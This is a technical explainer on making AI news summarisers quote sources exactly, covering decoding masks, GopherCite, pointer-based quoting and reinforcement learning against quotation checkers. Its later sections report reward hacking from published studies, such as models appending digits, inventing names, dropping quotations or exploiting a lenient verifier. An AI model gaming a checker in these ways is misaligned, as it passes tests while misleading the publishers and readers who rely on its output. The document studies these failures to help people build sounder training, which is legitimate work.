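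Suppose g is 0.2 after "We cannot", the vocabulary distribution assigns 0.4 to "wait" and 0.3 to "survive", and 90% of the attention is on "wait". The probability of "wait" is then 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.80. "Survive" does not occur in the source, but its probability is still 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06.

Even when g is zero, the quotation could be wrong, because the network copies one word at a time from anywhere in the document. If the remaining attention is on "lose", the text can continue as "We cannot lose half our customers", which nobody said, although every word comes from a quotation in the item.

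### GopherCite

DeepMind combined training and masking in GopherCite, a question-answering system with 280 billion parameters. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes how the system answers from web pages found with Google Search or from a document the user supplies. Each answer has a fixed format: a claim in angle brackets, the title of the page in round brackets, and a supporting quotation in square brackets, with per cent signs at the boundaries. The decoder switches states at these marks, allowing any token in the claim, only an exact page title in the round brackets, and only an exact passage in the square brackets.

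No suitable training data existed, so the researchers gave the original Gopher model a few examples and had it generate tens of thousands of answers. They kept the ones that human raters judged good and used 5,151 of them for 60 steps of supervised training. About 75% of the trained model's quotations on new questions were exact without masking. The researchers stopped training early to preserve the original model's variety and general abilities, and relied on the mask to make the remaining quotations exact.

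Their mask was still a prototype. During reinforcement learning, they also had to penalise answers with inexact quotations, wrong titles or broken formatting. The design guarantees exact quotations only if the program enforces it fully, so a publisher should still run the checker on the finished text.

Raters then counted an answer as good only if it was a plausible reply and the quotation supported all of it. The questions came from the datasets Natural Questions, which mostly has short factual answers, and ELI5, which asks for explanations. A reward model trained to predict the raters' preferences could choose the best of several answers.

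| Version | Good answers, Natural Questions | Good answers, ELI5 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training, one answer | 50.4% | 36.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, one answer | 60.9% | 46.3% |
| Supervised training, best of 64 | 80.0% | 57.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, best of 64 (ELI5: best of 16) | 74.8% | 66.9% |
| Dataset's own answer and passage | 83.5% | none available |

The percentages come from 115 and 121 questions, and each has a margin of error of about 6 to 8 points. Choosing among many answers helped most. For Natural Questions, it worked better with the supervised model, perhaps because reinforcement learning had made the answers less varied.

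An exact quotation may not support the answer it accompanies. For a simpler baseline, Menick and colleagues paired each correct answer from Natural Questions with a random sentence from the right Wikipedia article. Every quotation was exact, but raters accepted only 3.5% of the results.

Another comparison seems to count against masking. On ELI5, the original Gopher model received a few examples in its prompt and produced quotations under the mask. Raters judged 20.7% of its answers good, compared with 42.1% when a program chose the supporting passages by word overlap.

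However, both methods supplied exact passages, and they differed in several other ways. In the overlap version, the model wrote only the answer, and the program looked for a passage two sentences longer than the answer. The program did this for eight search results and kept the answer with the second-highest overlap, because that choice had scored best in earlier tests. In the masked version, the model had to produce both the answer and the quotation in the special format. The researchers did not rate the same prompt without a mask, so the 21-point gap does not measure the effect of masking.

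GopherCite can also decline to answer, replying "I don't know" when the reward model's score falls below a threshold. When it answered only the 70% of questions with the highest scores, more than 90% of its answers were good on Natural Questions and more than 80% on ELI5. A summariser could similarly leave out a quotation with a low score.

The researchers warn that "not all claims supported by evidence are true". They tested the system on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit false answers. Raters judged 59.3% of its answers plausible and supported, but only 22.2% truthful and informative. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, it answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan from a page about the drink. Having to quote a source encourages such answers, because a page that denies Red Bull gives people wings is hard to find. This is less of a problem for a faithful summariser,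 which has to report the source correctly whether or not the source is right.

### How masking distorts the choice of quotation

A mask blocks a wrong word only when the text reaches it, and by then the model may have started the wrong quotation. Suppose the summary has just opened a quotation from Ruiz with the word "We". The model gives "will" a probability of 0.6 and "cannot" 0.4, and the mask allows both. Without a mask, the model would complete Okafor's exact remark in only 10% of the runs that continue with "will", and most of those runs would instead become something Ruiz never said, such as "We will act before the winter". It would complete Ruiz's exact remark in 90% of the runs that continue with "cannot".

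| Quotation | Probability without a mask | With a mask | Without a mask, counting only exact quotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We will lose half our customers" | 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 | 60% | 14% |
| "We cannot wait for another winter" | 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 | 40% | 86% |

The mask forces the words after "will", so the decoder produces Okafor's remark 60% of the time. Greedy decoding would produce it every time. The alternative is to condition on success by keeping only the runs that would have produced an exact quotation without the mask. These runs have a total probability of 0.42, of which Okafor's remark accounts for 0.06, or 14%.

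In this example, masking replaces errors that the checker would catch with errors that it misses. Ruiz never said she would lose half her customers, but the words match a quotation in the source. A publisher who checked only whether quotations matched the source would see a perfect result, even though 60% of these texts name the wrong speaker.

The last column also matches the ideal model that Kim and colleagues define. *AdapTrack* (2025) states the same target as a ratio. If one valid text was six times as probable as another before the constraint, as Ruiz's remark is here, it should still be six times as probable afterwards. Over these quotations, the KL divergence from the original model is 0.87 for the ideal model and 1.42 for the masked one.

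The distortion can arise even when the model gives every sequence the same probability. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) uses a model that generates three digits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, under the rule that exactly one digit must be 1. The valid sequences 001, 010 and 100 should each have a probability of one third. Masking gives 100 a probability of one half and the others a quarter each, because half of the runs start with 1 and can only become 100, while the half that start with 0 are split between 010 and 001.

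### Correcting the distortion

The simplest correction is to generate without a mask and discard every text that violates the constraint. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) notes that the accepted texts follow the right distribution, but that the number of attempts has no limit. The example needs 2.4 attempts on average because its success rate is 42%, and it would need an average of 1,000 if the rate were one in a thousand.

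Other methods keep the mask and estimate how likely each choice is to succeed. If the decoder had the success rates in advance, it could multiply the probability of "will" by 0.1 and that of "cannot" by 0.9 and get exactly the right proportions. *GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) describes one family of methods that estimates these rates and another that generates several masked texts and weights them.

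Weighting corrects for the probability that the mask removes. At each step, α is the share of the model's probability that was on allowed words before masking. A quotation's weight is the product of these shares, which is 0.1 for Okafor's remark and 0.9 for Ruiz's. Suppose ten masked runs produce Okafor's remark six times and Ruiz's four times. The total weights are 0.6 and 3.6, so choosing a run in proportion to its weight gives Ruiz's remark 86% of the time. With only one run, there is nothing to choose from, so the distortion remains.

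*Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* approaches the target through Markov chain Monte Carlo, a method that starts with one valid text and repeatedly proposes a replacement, which is either accepted or rejected. In the simplest version for this example, the masked decoder generates each proposal. The program always accepts a move from Okafor's remark to Ruiz's, but accepts the reverse move only one time in nine. After many rounds, Ruiz's remark appears six times as often as Okafor's, which matches the target. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* improves the proposals by using a simpler model for which a program can take the whole constraint into account.

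Beam search can also help, because it keeps both "We will" and "We cannot" as candidates. However, it has to rank them by the model's original probabilities. The mask gives each forced word a probability of 1, so Okafor's remark would keep its score of 0.6 to the end and still win. With the original probabilities, its score falls to 0.06 and it loses to Ruiz's remark, which scores 0.36. *From RAG to RICHES* uses beam search for its constrained passages but warns that it can harm free text, and suggests combining it with another method there.

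In *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026), the model first writes an unconstrained draft, then generates the final text under the mask with the draft in its context. The draft is meant to raise α, the total probability the model gives to the allowed words before the mask applies. The paper measures the distortion at a single step as log(1/α), which is 0.22 when α is 0.80 and 3.0 when α is 0.05. A draft stating that Ruiz wants the bridge closed before winter could make "cannot" more probable than "will". However, the draft can be wrong, and the method does not restore the model's original distribution.

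All of these methods add computation, some of them a lot. In *The Parser Already Knows*, Özgü, Wu and colleagues describe repeated sampling as computationally demanding and propose a correction that needs less computation. Tuccio and colleagues instead train the model to write well under a mask, so most of the added computation happens during training.

A news summariser has an easier option, because most articles contain few quotations. If the publisher allows only complete quotations, the program can have the model score each one in full, then pick one at random with probability proportional to its score. This gives the quotations their exact probabilities, 14% and 86% in the example. An article with 20 quotations needs 20 scores, which the model can calculate together.

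Conditioning on the whole summary also makes quotations less common. Suppose the model quotes in half of its summaries and copies the quotation exactly in 42% of those. Among the summaries that pass the checker, 30% contain a quotation (0.21 out of 0.71). With a mask, the share stays at 50%. A publisher who wants quotations may therefore prefer to apply the correction only after the opening quotation mark.

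### Knowing where to stop

A mask ensures that copied words come from the source, but does not determine which passage the model copies or when it stops. *When Copying Is Hard* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four tasks. Models had to extract clauses from contracts into JSON, copy evidence from scientific articles, explain and reproduce a piece of code, and copy long random strings that resemble encryption keys. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the expected text exactly, apart from minor differences in spacing.

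The models made two main kinds of error. In a drift, the model changes something mid-passage, as when Qwen3-8B lowercased a capital P in a random string. In an overrun, it copies correctly but continues past the end of the requested passage. An overrun passes the quotation checker because every word is in the source, and a mask will not prevent it.

CopyGen adds three small networks to a model without changing the model itself. When the last few output tokens match a passage in the source, one network decides whether to start copying, and another proposes how many tokens to copy. The model then scores the proposed tokens one by one, and CopyGen calculates the gap between the scores of the next source token and the best alternative. This gap is large for most correctly copied tokens. Drifts occur when the right token scores just below an alternative, and overruns occur when the next source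 token scores just above one.

The third network adjusts the gap, raising it within a passage and lowering it at the end. The program copies tokens until the adjusted gap falls to zero or below. A fixed adjustment worked much worse, because drifts and overruns can have similar gaps but need opposite corrections.

The table gives the percentage of exact answers, averaged over Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Ministral-8B. The "source mask" is a rule-based decoder that allows only continuations consistent with the source.

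| Task | Original models | Source mask | CopyGen | Fine-tuned models | Fine-tuned with CopyGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | 13.7 | 0.0 | 23.6 | 95.0 | 95.3 |
| Scientific articles | 62.3 | 62.5 | 86.4 | 90.6 | 90.8 |
| Code | 76.9 | 89.4 | 82.7 | 98.3 | 99.0 |
| Random strings | 54.5 | 54.5 | 88.4 | 81.3 | 95.7 |
| Average | 51.9 | 51.6 | 70.3 | 91.3 | 95.2 |

CopyGen raised the average by 18 points without fine-tuning, but fine-tuning alone raised it by 39. When the researchers added CopyGen to the fine-tuned models, nearly all of the further gain came from random strings, and the gain on contracts, articles and code was less than one point. A publisher with several hundred good examples should therefore try ordinary fine-tuning first. CopyGen also needs suitable examples. When the researchers trained it for Qwen3-8B on articles and code and tested it on contracts, it did not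 improve the exact-match rate.

CopyGen generates text faster than the original models because it can output a long passage in one step. It averaged 901 tokens per second, compared with 59 for the original models, although random strings account for much of the difference.

The source mask scored zero on contracts because the clauses had to fit inside JSON strings, which is the formatting problem described earlier. Zhang, Gao and colleagues attribute the weak results of rule-based copying to its inability to find where the requested passage starts and stops. A strict mask should prevent changed letters, but the result on random strings stayed the same, so their mask may have been looser than the two-state decoder above.

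CopyGen alone cannot rule out a wrong word, because it can adjust the scores only by a limited amount, even when it rejects a passage and generates a single token instead. For the quotation rule, a publisher could combine it with a mask and use CopyGen only to determine when to stop.

Larger models also made mistakes on these tasks. DeepSeek-V4-Pro averaged 82.5% but scored only 56.0% on contracts. The other two commercial models tested, GPT-4.1-nano and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, are small and no longer recent, so the results are weak evidence of how the strongest current systems would perform.

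### Letting software insert the quotation

A system can avoid copying errors if the model never writes the quotation. The program numbers the quotations in the source document, and the model writes a pointer where a quotation belongs, as in "Ruiz said [1]". The program then replaces the pointer with the stored text. Willison calls this pattern Deterministic Quoting and credits it to Matt Yeung.

This removes several of the problems above. Software copies a string of 500 words as reliably as one of five, and it needs no rule for tokens at the edges. The model also chooses between complete quotations instead of committing to one when it writes "We". After the model writes "[1]", the software supplies the exact wording, so forbidding invalid numbers does not distort the choice between the valid ones. If the software also inserts the speaker's name, and the stored name is right, it prevents sentence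 D too.

Masking requires access to the model's scores at every step, which a publisher has when it runs the model itself. Pointers work with any model that can write a number.

Anthropic's *Citations* documents a product of this kind, available for all active Claude models. The software divides plain text and PDF documents into sentences. Claude writes its answer and marks which source sentences support each claim, and the software turns these marks into quoted text and locations. Customers do not pay for the quoted text as output tokens. In May 2026, Anthropic described the citations as "guaranteed to contain valid pointers", but the documentation no longer includes that sentence.

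By default, the smallest passage that Claude can cite is a sentence. In the Elm Street item, this would be Ruiz's remark and the words "said Dana Ruiz, the city engineer". A publisher can instead divide the text into its own blocks, for example one for each speaker's remark. Smaller blocks allow shorter quotations, but they also make it possible to cut "wait for another winter" out of Ruiz's remark.

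The quoted text appears in a separate field beside Claude's own prose, but Claude can still type quotation marks in that prose, so a summariser that relies on pointers has to forbid or reject any quotation mark the software did not insert. The inserted text may also fit badly into the sentence around it, as in 'Ruiz said that the city "We cannot wait for another winter"'.

A pointer can be valid and still lead to the wrong passage, or it can be missing. When customers use the feature to extract several values from a document, Anthropic advises them to check that each value has at least one citation, because the system does not guarantee one.

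## Reinforcement learning with the checker as reward

A mask works only if a program can identify at each step which tokens would break the rule. Some rules, such as Korbak and colleagues' minimum of four names, apply to the finished summary. A named-entity recogniser may also need the rest of a sentence to classify "May" as a politician or a month. Reinforcement learning can use such checkers unchanged, because they only have to score complete texts.

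The model trains on summaries it writes itself, so training also covers mistakes that clean reference summaries never contain. When the model opens a quotation with *Ruiz said "The*, the checker returns 0 and training makes this opening less probable. The publisher needs source documents for this training but no reference summaries.

### The policy gradient

With b(x,c) as the reward, the average reward for a source document is the share of the model's texts that obey the rule. Raising the average reward therefore lowers the violation rate directly. The slope that the optimiser follows is

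∇ Σ π(x|c) b(x,c) = Σ π(x|c) b(x,c) ∇ log π(x|c)

where ∇ stands for the slope with respect to the model's parameters and the sums run over all possible texts. The two sides are equal because the slope of π is π times the slope of log π. The checker enters the formula only as a number, 0 or 1, so it needs no slope of its own.

Summing over all possible texts is infeasible, so training samples a batch of texts from the model and averages b(x,c) ∇ log π(x|c) over them. This is the basic REINFORCE algorithm. Its estimates vary a lot between batches, as Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022) explain in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models with no Catastrophic Forgetting*. Subtracting a baseline, usually the mean reward, from each reward can reduce this variation without changing the expected gradient. If three of four summaries pass the check, the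 mean is 0.75, so each passing summary gets a weight of +0.25 and the failing one gets −0.75.

The weight applies to every token in the text, so when the model writes sentence C, training lowers the probability of "Ruiz said" as well as "survive". Over many samples, most of the effect on "Ruiz said" cancels out because it also appears in texts that pass, but "survive" inside the quotation marks appears only in texts that fail.

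### The best possible model under a KL penalty

With a KL penalty of weight β, training maximises

J(π) = Σ π(x|c) b(x,c) − β KL(π‖a)

where a is the original model. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues prove which distribution gives the highest value. It multiplies the original probability of each text by exp(b/β) and divides by the total:

π\*(x|c) = a(x|c) exp(b(x,c)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ a(x|c) exp(b(x,c)/β)

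To see why, solve this formula for a(x|c) and substitute the result into J. The rewards cancel, leaving

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π\*)

Z does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative, so J is highest when π equals π\*.

The violation rate of π\* follows from the same formula. Let v₀ be the violation rate of the original model for the source document. Texts that break the rule have a reward of 0, so their total weight stays at v₀. The weight of the other texts grows from 1 − v₀ to (1 − v₀) exp(1/β). The new violation rate is therefore

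v₀ / (v₀ + (1 − v₀) exp(1/β))

The table gives the result for a model that starts with a violation rate of 25% and for one that almost always fails.

| β | Starting from 25% | Starting from 99.4% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.9% | 98.4% |
| 0.5 | 4.3% | 95.7% |
| 0.1 | 0.0015% | 0.75% |

With β at 0.1, the first model would misquote in about one summary in 66,000. The rate never reaches zero, because exp(1/β) is finite for any β above zero. Even a perfectly trained model would therefore not meet the strict definition of a hard constraint.

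As β falls towards zero, π\* approaches the original model conditioned on compliance, which is Kim and colleagues' ideal model. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) interprets this as Bayesian inference, with the original model as the prior belief and the reward as the evidence. If β is exactly zero, however, no penalty keeps the model close to its original distribution. Every model that always passes then has the same average reward, including one that answers every request with "The council voted". Korbak calls this loss of variety distribution collapse and notes that it can occur even when the reward is correct.

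### Why training may miss the optimum

π\* is the best of all possible distributions, but a real model may be unable to represent it. To match π\* exactly, the model would have to use a single set of parameters to compute, for every source document and at every token, how likely the rest of the text is to pass the check.

The training signal also weakens as the model improves. Many current systems use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which generates a group of texts for each source document and weights each text by its reward minus the group's mean reward. If all the texts in a group pass, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from that group. With groups of eight, only 7.7% of groups contain a violation when the violation rate is 1%, and only 0.8% do when it is 0.1%. *Procedure without Judgment* (2026) trains small models against an exact checker and ends a run after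 ten consecutive steps in which rewards don't differ within any group. At that point, the model's violation rate could still be too high for a publisher to accept.

Another problem is that the policy gradient favours whichever way of passing is already most common. Suppose that for the Elm Street item the original model leaves out quotations in 50% of its summaries, quotes exactly in 25% and misquotes in 25%. As a simplification, treat these as three outcomes of one softmax, each with its own score. The policy gradient changes each score in proportion to

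π(i) × (reward of i − average reward)

The average reward is 0.75, so the changes are as follows.

| Outcome | Probability | Reward | Change in score | Probability after one step of size 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No quotation | 50% | 1 | +0.125 | 54.5% |
| Exact quotation | 25% | 1 | +0.0625 | 25.6% |
| Misquotation | 25% | 0 | −0.1875 | 19.9% |

The score for leaving out quotations rises twice as fast as the score for quoting exactly, although both have the same reward. The ratio between the two would stay at 2 to 1 under π\*, but in training it grows with every step unless the KL penalty holds it back.

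*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows how far such a shift can go when the checker accepts some wrong answers. The researchers trained fine-tuned models with GRPO on only 320 sampled responses per run. The share of responses that the checker accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. All five runs changed in the same direction. The share of accepted responses that were wrong rose from 56% to 98%. Under π\*, that share would have stayed at 56%, because π\* preserves the proportions among accepted texts. The checker already accepted many wrong answers from the starting models, so the figures do not show how quickly a model would discover a loophole by itself.

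### When almost every text fails

Reinforcement learning can only reward texts that the model produces. If 0.6% of its texts pass the check, the probability that a batch of 16 contains at least one pass is 1 − 0.994¹⁶, or about 9%. In the other 91% of batches, every text receives a reward of zero. A batch would need 383 texts to have a 90% chance of at least one pass.

The simplest remedy is to train on good examples first. GopherCite quoted exactly about 75% of the time before reinforcement learning, so nearly every batch contained successes. Another remedy is partial credit, for instance a reward equal to the share of quoted words that match the source. This gives the model something to learn from when no text passes, but it changes the optimum. Four of the five words in sentence C's quotation come from Ruiz's remark, so C would earn 0.8, only 0.2 less than an exact quotation. If every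 violation earned 0.8, the best model with β at 0.1 would violate the constraint 4.3% of the time, compared with 0.0015% under the strict reward. A publisher who starts with partial credit should therefore switch to the strict reward once enough texts pass.

Experiments with search agents also suggest that a strict reward can be a poor start for a small model. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) compares three rewards for Qwen3.5-0.8B, a model with under a billion parameters that answers questions using a search tool. Training raised the average share of exactly correct answers from 9.2% to between 27.1% and 30.7%. The reward that counted only exact matches gave the worst results in all three repetitions, even on exact-match accuracy. The researchers suspect, but did not establish, that it created too little difference within each group of answers.

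*EAGER* (Adjali, Liang and colleagues, 2026) creates such differences deliberately. Its models extract events from text, and each prompt lists the type of event to look for along with some types that do not occur in the text. In ordinary GRPO-style training, all the outputs in a group answer the same prompt and tend to be alike. *EAGER* gives each output its own random selection of irrelevant types, which makes the task harder for some outputs than for others. Fewer groups then had identical rewards. A publisher training a summariser could try adding different unrelated quotations to each copy of the source document, though nobody appears to have tested this.

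### Matching a distribution

The method of Korbak and colleagues, conditional distributional policy gradients (CDPG), starts from the distribution that the publisher wants. This is the original model conditioned on compliance:

p(x|c) = a(x|c) b(x,c) / (1 − v₀)

Training then brings the model π as close as possible to p, averaged over many source documents. It repeats the following steps.

1. Draw a batch of source documents and have the current model write several texts for each.
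2. For every text, run the checker and calculate a(x|c) b(x,c).
3. For each source document, estimate 1 − v₀ as the average of a(x|c) b(x,c) / π(x|c) over its texts.
4. Raise the log-probability of each text in proportion to the weight p(x|c) / π(x|c).

A text that fails the check has a weight of zero. A passing text has a weight of 2 if the model writes it half as often as it should, and 0.5 if twice as often. If the original model would almost never use a trick that satisfies the checker, texts that use it have a tiny p(x|c), and their weight falls as soon as the model starts to write them.

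The weight takes the place of the reward in the policy gradient, and Korbak and colleagues call it a "pseudoreward". They stress that the similarity is "fairly superficial", because the method matches a distribution rather than maximising a reward. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues show the difference in the formulas. The weight contains π, so it changes with the model, and maximising its average would require an extra term in the gradient.

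CDPG also minimises KL(p‖π), the divergence in the opposite direction from the KL penalty. This is infinite for a model that never quotes if p sometimes does. In the Elm Street example, where p quotes in a third of its summaries, KL(π‖p) for the same model is only 0.41 nats. CDPG therefore preserves the variety of the texts better. But it penalises violations less, because a violation rate of v adds only −log(1 − v) to KL(p‖π), as in likelihood training on clean references.

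### Numerals and names

Korbak and colleagues tested CDPG on t5-small, a model of about 60 million parameters. In the first task, the model translated English sentences from the proceedings of the European Parliament into French. The checker returned 1 if the translation contained the matching digit for every number word in the English sentence, such as "2" for "two". The model normally writes "deux", so only 0.6% of its translations passed at first.

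The researchers trained on 5,000 sentences and compared CDPG with REINFORCE and a version that had a KL penalty and adjusted β during training. CDPG raised the share of translations that passed from 0.006 to about 0.7. Their BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, hardly fell. A small drop was unavoidable because the human translations rarely use digits.

REINFORCE also made more translations pass, but it did so by appending all the digits to the end of each one, and the BLEU score collapsed. The checker accepts these translations because it does not test where the digits appear.

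The KL-penalised version stayed close to the original model and did not improve compliance. The formula for π\* may explain why. When 99.4% of texts fail, moving to full compliance adds at least −log 0.006, or 5.1 nats, of KL divergence and raises the expected reward by at most 0.994. If β is above about 0.19, full compliance therefore scores lower on the penalised objective than no change.

After training with CDPG, about 30% of the translations still broke the rule. The penalty in KL(p‖π) had by then fallen from 5.1 nats to only 0.36, which may help explain why the method did not improve further.

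The second task used 5,000 CNN and *Daily Mail* articles for training, with the rule about four names. After CDPG, the summaries contained more names on average, and a larger share of these names occurred in the source document. The summaries also included more of the names in the reference summaries. The ROUGE score rose too, although the training never used the references. Korbak and colleagues suggest that the original model had mentioned too few names.

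REINFORCE added many names, but the share of names that occurred in the source did not rise, and many of the new ones were irrelevant or invented. ROUGE fell. If most of the original summaries failed because they had fewer than four names, adding names was probably the quickest way to pass more often. The KL-penalised version again barely changed. For this task, the researchers report the average share of supported names but not the share of summaries that passed.

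They also trained a small code model, GPT-Neo, to write Python functions that compile. CDPG raised the share that compiled from about 40% to 65%. The model trained with REINFORCE produced shorter functions, which have less room for mistakes, and the version trained with a KL penalty produced simple functions full of repetition.

When the researchers replaced the separate estimate of 1 − v₀ for each document with one running average, the results for summaries were worse on every measure and less stable. The pass rate varied more between news articles than between functions, so the change did less harm to code. In later experiments without source documents, Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues added a baseline to a related method, and the models satisfied their constraints more often. With a baseline, a failing text has a negative weight instead of zero.

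These results are dated, since current models are thousands of times larger and most can follow an instruction to write digits. The digits at the end of the translations still clearly show what happens when a checker tests for less than the publisher wants.

### How models game a quotation reward

A quotation checker used as a reward has several loopholes of this kind.

| How the model earns the reward | Elm Street example | Counter-term |
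|---|---|---|
| It does not quote | "The council voted to close the bridge." | require a quotation if the source document has one |
| It quotes a word or two | Ruiz wants the work done before "winter". | require a minimum length or a complete remark |
| It quotes something beside the point | a summary of the vote that quotes only Okafor on his customers | compare with passages that an editor has chosen |
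| It quotes too much | both remarks in full, with no summary | charge for each surplus quotation |
| It misreports a remark without quotation marks | Ruiz said they could not survive another winter. | none that compares strings |

Leaving out quotations is the easiest of these to learn, and the KL penalty may not prevent it. In the earlier example, half of the original model's summaries have no quotation and a quarter misquote. A model that never quotes always passes the check, with a KL divergence of 0.69 nats from the original model. The table shows J, the reward minus the penalty.

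| Model | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Model that never quotes | 0.65 | 0.93 |
| Best possible model | 0.88 | 0.97 |

A model that stops quoting does worse than the original when β is 0.5, but gets most of the possible gain when β is 0.1. A large β therefore preserves quotations but allows violations, while a small β reduces violations but lets the model drop quotations. The publisher can avoid this trade-off by making the checker require a minimum number of quotations.

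A minimum can lead to padding. In *Procedure without Judgment*, small models had to choose the smallest set of items sufficient for a task. The first reward gave 0.20 for an exactly correct set and much of the rest for completeness, and the models learned to add unnecessary items. The revised reward gives 0.50 for an exact set and deducts 0.05 for each surplus item. Suppose two items are enough and the model chooses those two plus two others. With the usual definitions of recall and precision, and ignoring a small penalty for lookups, this answer would score 0.73 under the first reward and 0.33 under the second. An exact answer would score 1 under both.

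Adjali and colleagues combine six rewards, one of which checks whether each extracted phrase appears word for word in the source text. Alone, this reward would favour a few safe phrases or very long ones. Other rewards therefore measure how many of the correct events the output covers, and penalise it for listing more events than there are or using phrases that are too long. The program scales each reward separately within a group before adding them up, so that a reward with large swings does not dominate the others. This balances the training signals but does not make the word-for-word rule a hard constraint, because a model can still offset an invented phrase by earning reward elsewhere.

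*Veri-R1* (2025) addresses irrelevant evidence in claim verification. Its evidence reward compares the passages the model selects with a list of correct passages, and is highest only when the two match exactly. A separate weight lowers the reward for a correct verdict reached by an unsound shortcut, such as judging a claim to be supported after checking only one part of it. For a summariser, both measures require someone to mark the right quotations in advance.

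A citation can be wrong even when the checker confirms that the cited document exists. *HERALD* (2026) tests rewards for systems that search for documents and cite them, by altering finished answers and recalculating the reward. One reward caught invented document numbers in all 593 attempts. It missed 4.30% of the changes that cited a real document the system had not retrieved, or 6.66% when the researchers picked the most favourable document. A stricter reward still missed 3.37%. Replacing the citation sometimes removed one penalty while adding another, so the two partly cancelled out. A publisher who adds up several penalties can avoid this by giving zero reward to any text that fails the strict check.

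*GenProve* (2026) uses supervised training on examples labelled as quotation, compression or inference, then rewards both the answer and its stated origin. Models did well at quoting but struggled to identify the evidence for statements they had inferred. Rewarding support can also encourage copying where a publisher would prefer a summary. In *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026), sentences that models wrote themselves were unsupported 2.3 to 4.4 times as often as copied ones.

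### Training a model to write under a mask

*GrammarRL*, by Tuccio and colleagues, combines reinforcement learning with constrained decoding. The constraint guarantees that every text obeys the rule, in training and in use, so the checker would give every text a reward of 1 and the model would learn nothing from it. Instead, training rewards the model for choosing a good text among the valid ones. The researchers argue that comparing valid with invalid texts gives a weak signal anyway if most samples are invalid.

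They calculate two rewards with a frozen copy of the original model. The direct reward is the average log-probability of the output's tokens, given the input. The copy runs without the mask, so words that the mask forced keep their low original probability. In the earlier example, the mask could lead the model from "We will" into Okafor's remark although Ruiz was speaking. Over the five words after "We", Okafor's remark has an average log-probability of −0.56 and Ruiz's has −0.20. The direct reward therefore teaches the model to choose "cannot" before the mask has to force a word.

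For the reverse reward, the frozen model calculates how probable the original input is given the output. An output that leaves out most of the input's information makes the input hard to reconstruct, so its reward is low. By default, both rewards count equally after scaling.

For each input, the model samples three outputs under the mask, and beam search adds a fourth. Training compares each output's reward with the average of the other three, and a KL penalty (β = 0.02) limits drift from the original model. The procedure requires no reference outputs.

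Tuccio and colleagues tested Llama models of three sizes on translating English into gloss (written labels for the signs of a sign language), sorting scientific abstracts into subject areas, and extracting names. The table gives scores out of 100 for the smallest and largest models, all using a mask.

| Task | Model size | Original, greedy decoding | Original, beam search | *GrammarRL*, greedy decoding |
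|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gloss | 1 billion | 34.2 | 39.0 | 57.0 |
| Gloss | 8 billion | 61.1 | 63.2 | 75.4 |
| Abstracts | 1 billion | 38.4 | 38.5 | 39.4 |
| Abstracts | 8 billion | 47.8 | 51.2 | 56.0 |
| Names | 1 billion | 43.5 | 59.0 | 57.8 |
| Names | 8 billion | 75.2 | 85.7 | 78.7 |

Training improved on greedy decoding by an average of 9.8 points across all tasks and model sizes, without slowing generation. Beam search with the original model remained better at extracting names. On gloss, the smallest model also beat methods that generate ten samples and reweight them, but it did not beat them on abstracts. The researchers trained each configuration only once, so the scores do not show how much results vary between training runs.

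One gloss example resembles the quotation from Okafor. The original model chose "THE" as its first token with a probability of 0.82. The gloss vocabulary has no "THE", so the mask forced the model to complete it as "THEREFORE-DESC", which was wrong. The trained model did not start with "THE".

The model can exploit either reward when it is used alone. With only the direct reward, the smallest model left empty 23.71% of the name fields that should have had an entry, compared with 8.56% before training. An empty field is always valid and often probable, much like a summary without quotations. With only the reverse reward, the share fell to 2.12%, but the overall score was lower than with the direct reward, probably because the model filled fields with wrong names. On this task, the best mixture gave the reverse reward a quarter of the weight.

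Training took 5 to 18 hours on one H100, an AI processor, and changing the grammar requires a new run. Tuccio and colleagues did not test quotations. Their grammars limit the output to fixed vocabularies, whereas the index of allowed quotations changes with every source document. A publisher would have to train on many different articles and then measure whether the model still chooses the right quotation in new ones.

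## Reinforcement learning with a judge of support as reward

Sentence A, which reverses the council's vote, and sentence D, which attributes Ruiz's remark to Okafor, both pass the checks on quotations, names and numbers. If the reward comes from those checks, both sentences get a 1 and training does not make them rarer. To penalise them, the reward has to come from a judge, meaning a person or model that estimates whether the source document supports the summary. Such a judge makes mistakes that a string comparison does not, so how strictly the constraint is enforced depends on the judge's accuracy.

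### How training exploits a judge's mistakes

Suppose that 40% of a model's summaries of the Elm Street item are faithful and the rest are false. The judge passes every faithful summary and 5% of the false ones. Out of 100 summaries, 40 faithful and 3 false ones pass, so 7% of the accepted summaries are false. If only 20% of the model's summaries were faithful, 17% of the accepted summaries would be false (4 out of 24).

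Under a KL penalty, the optimal model keeps the relative probabilities of accepted texts unchanged, so even ideal training with this yes-or-no judge would leave 7% of the summaries false.

Many judges return a score instead, which can make the result much worse. Suppose the three false summaries that pass all resemble sentence D. The judge gives them 0.97, because nearly every word comes from the item, and gives faithful paraphrases 0.90. The table applies the formula for the best possible model to these invented numbers.

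| Summaries | Judge's score | Before training | β = 0.1 | β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 0.90 | 40% | 87% | 29% |
| Like sentence D | 0.97 | 3% | 13% | 71% |
| Other false summaries | 0.02 | 57% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| Average score | | 0.40 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

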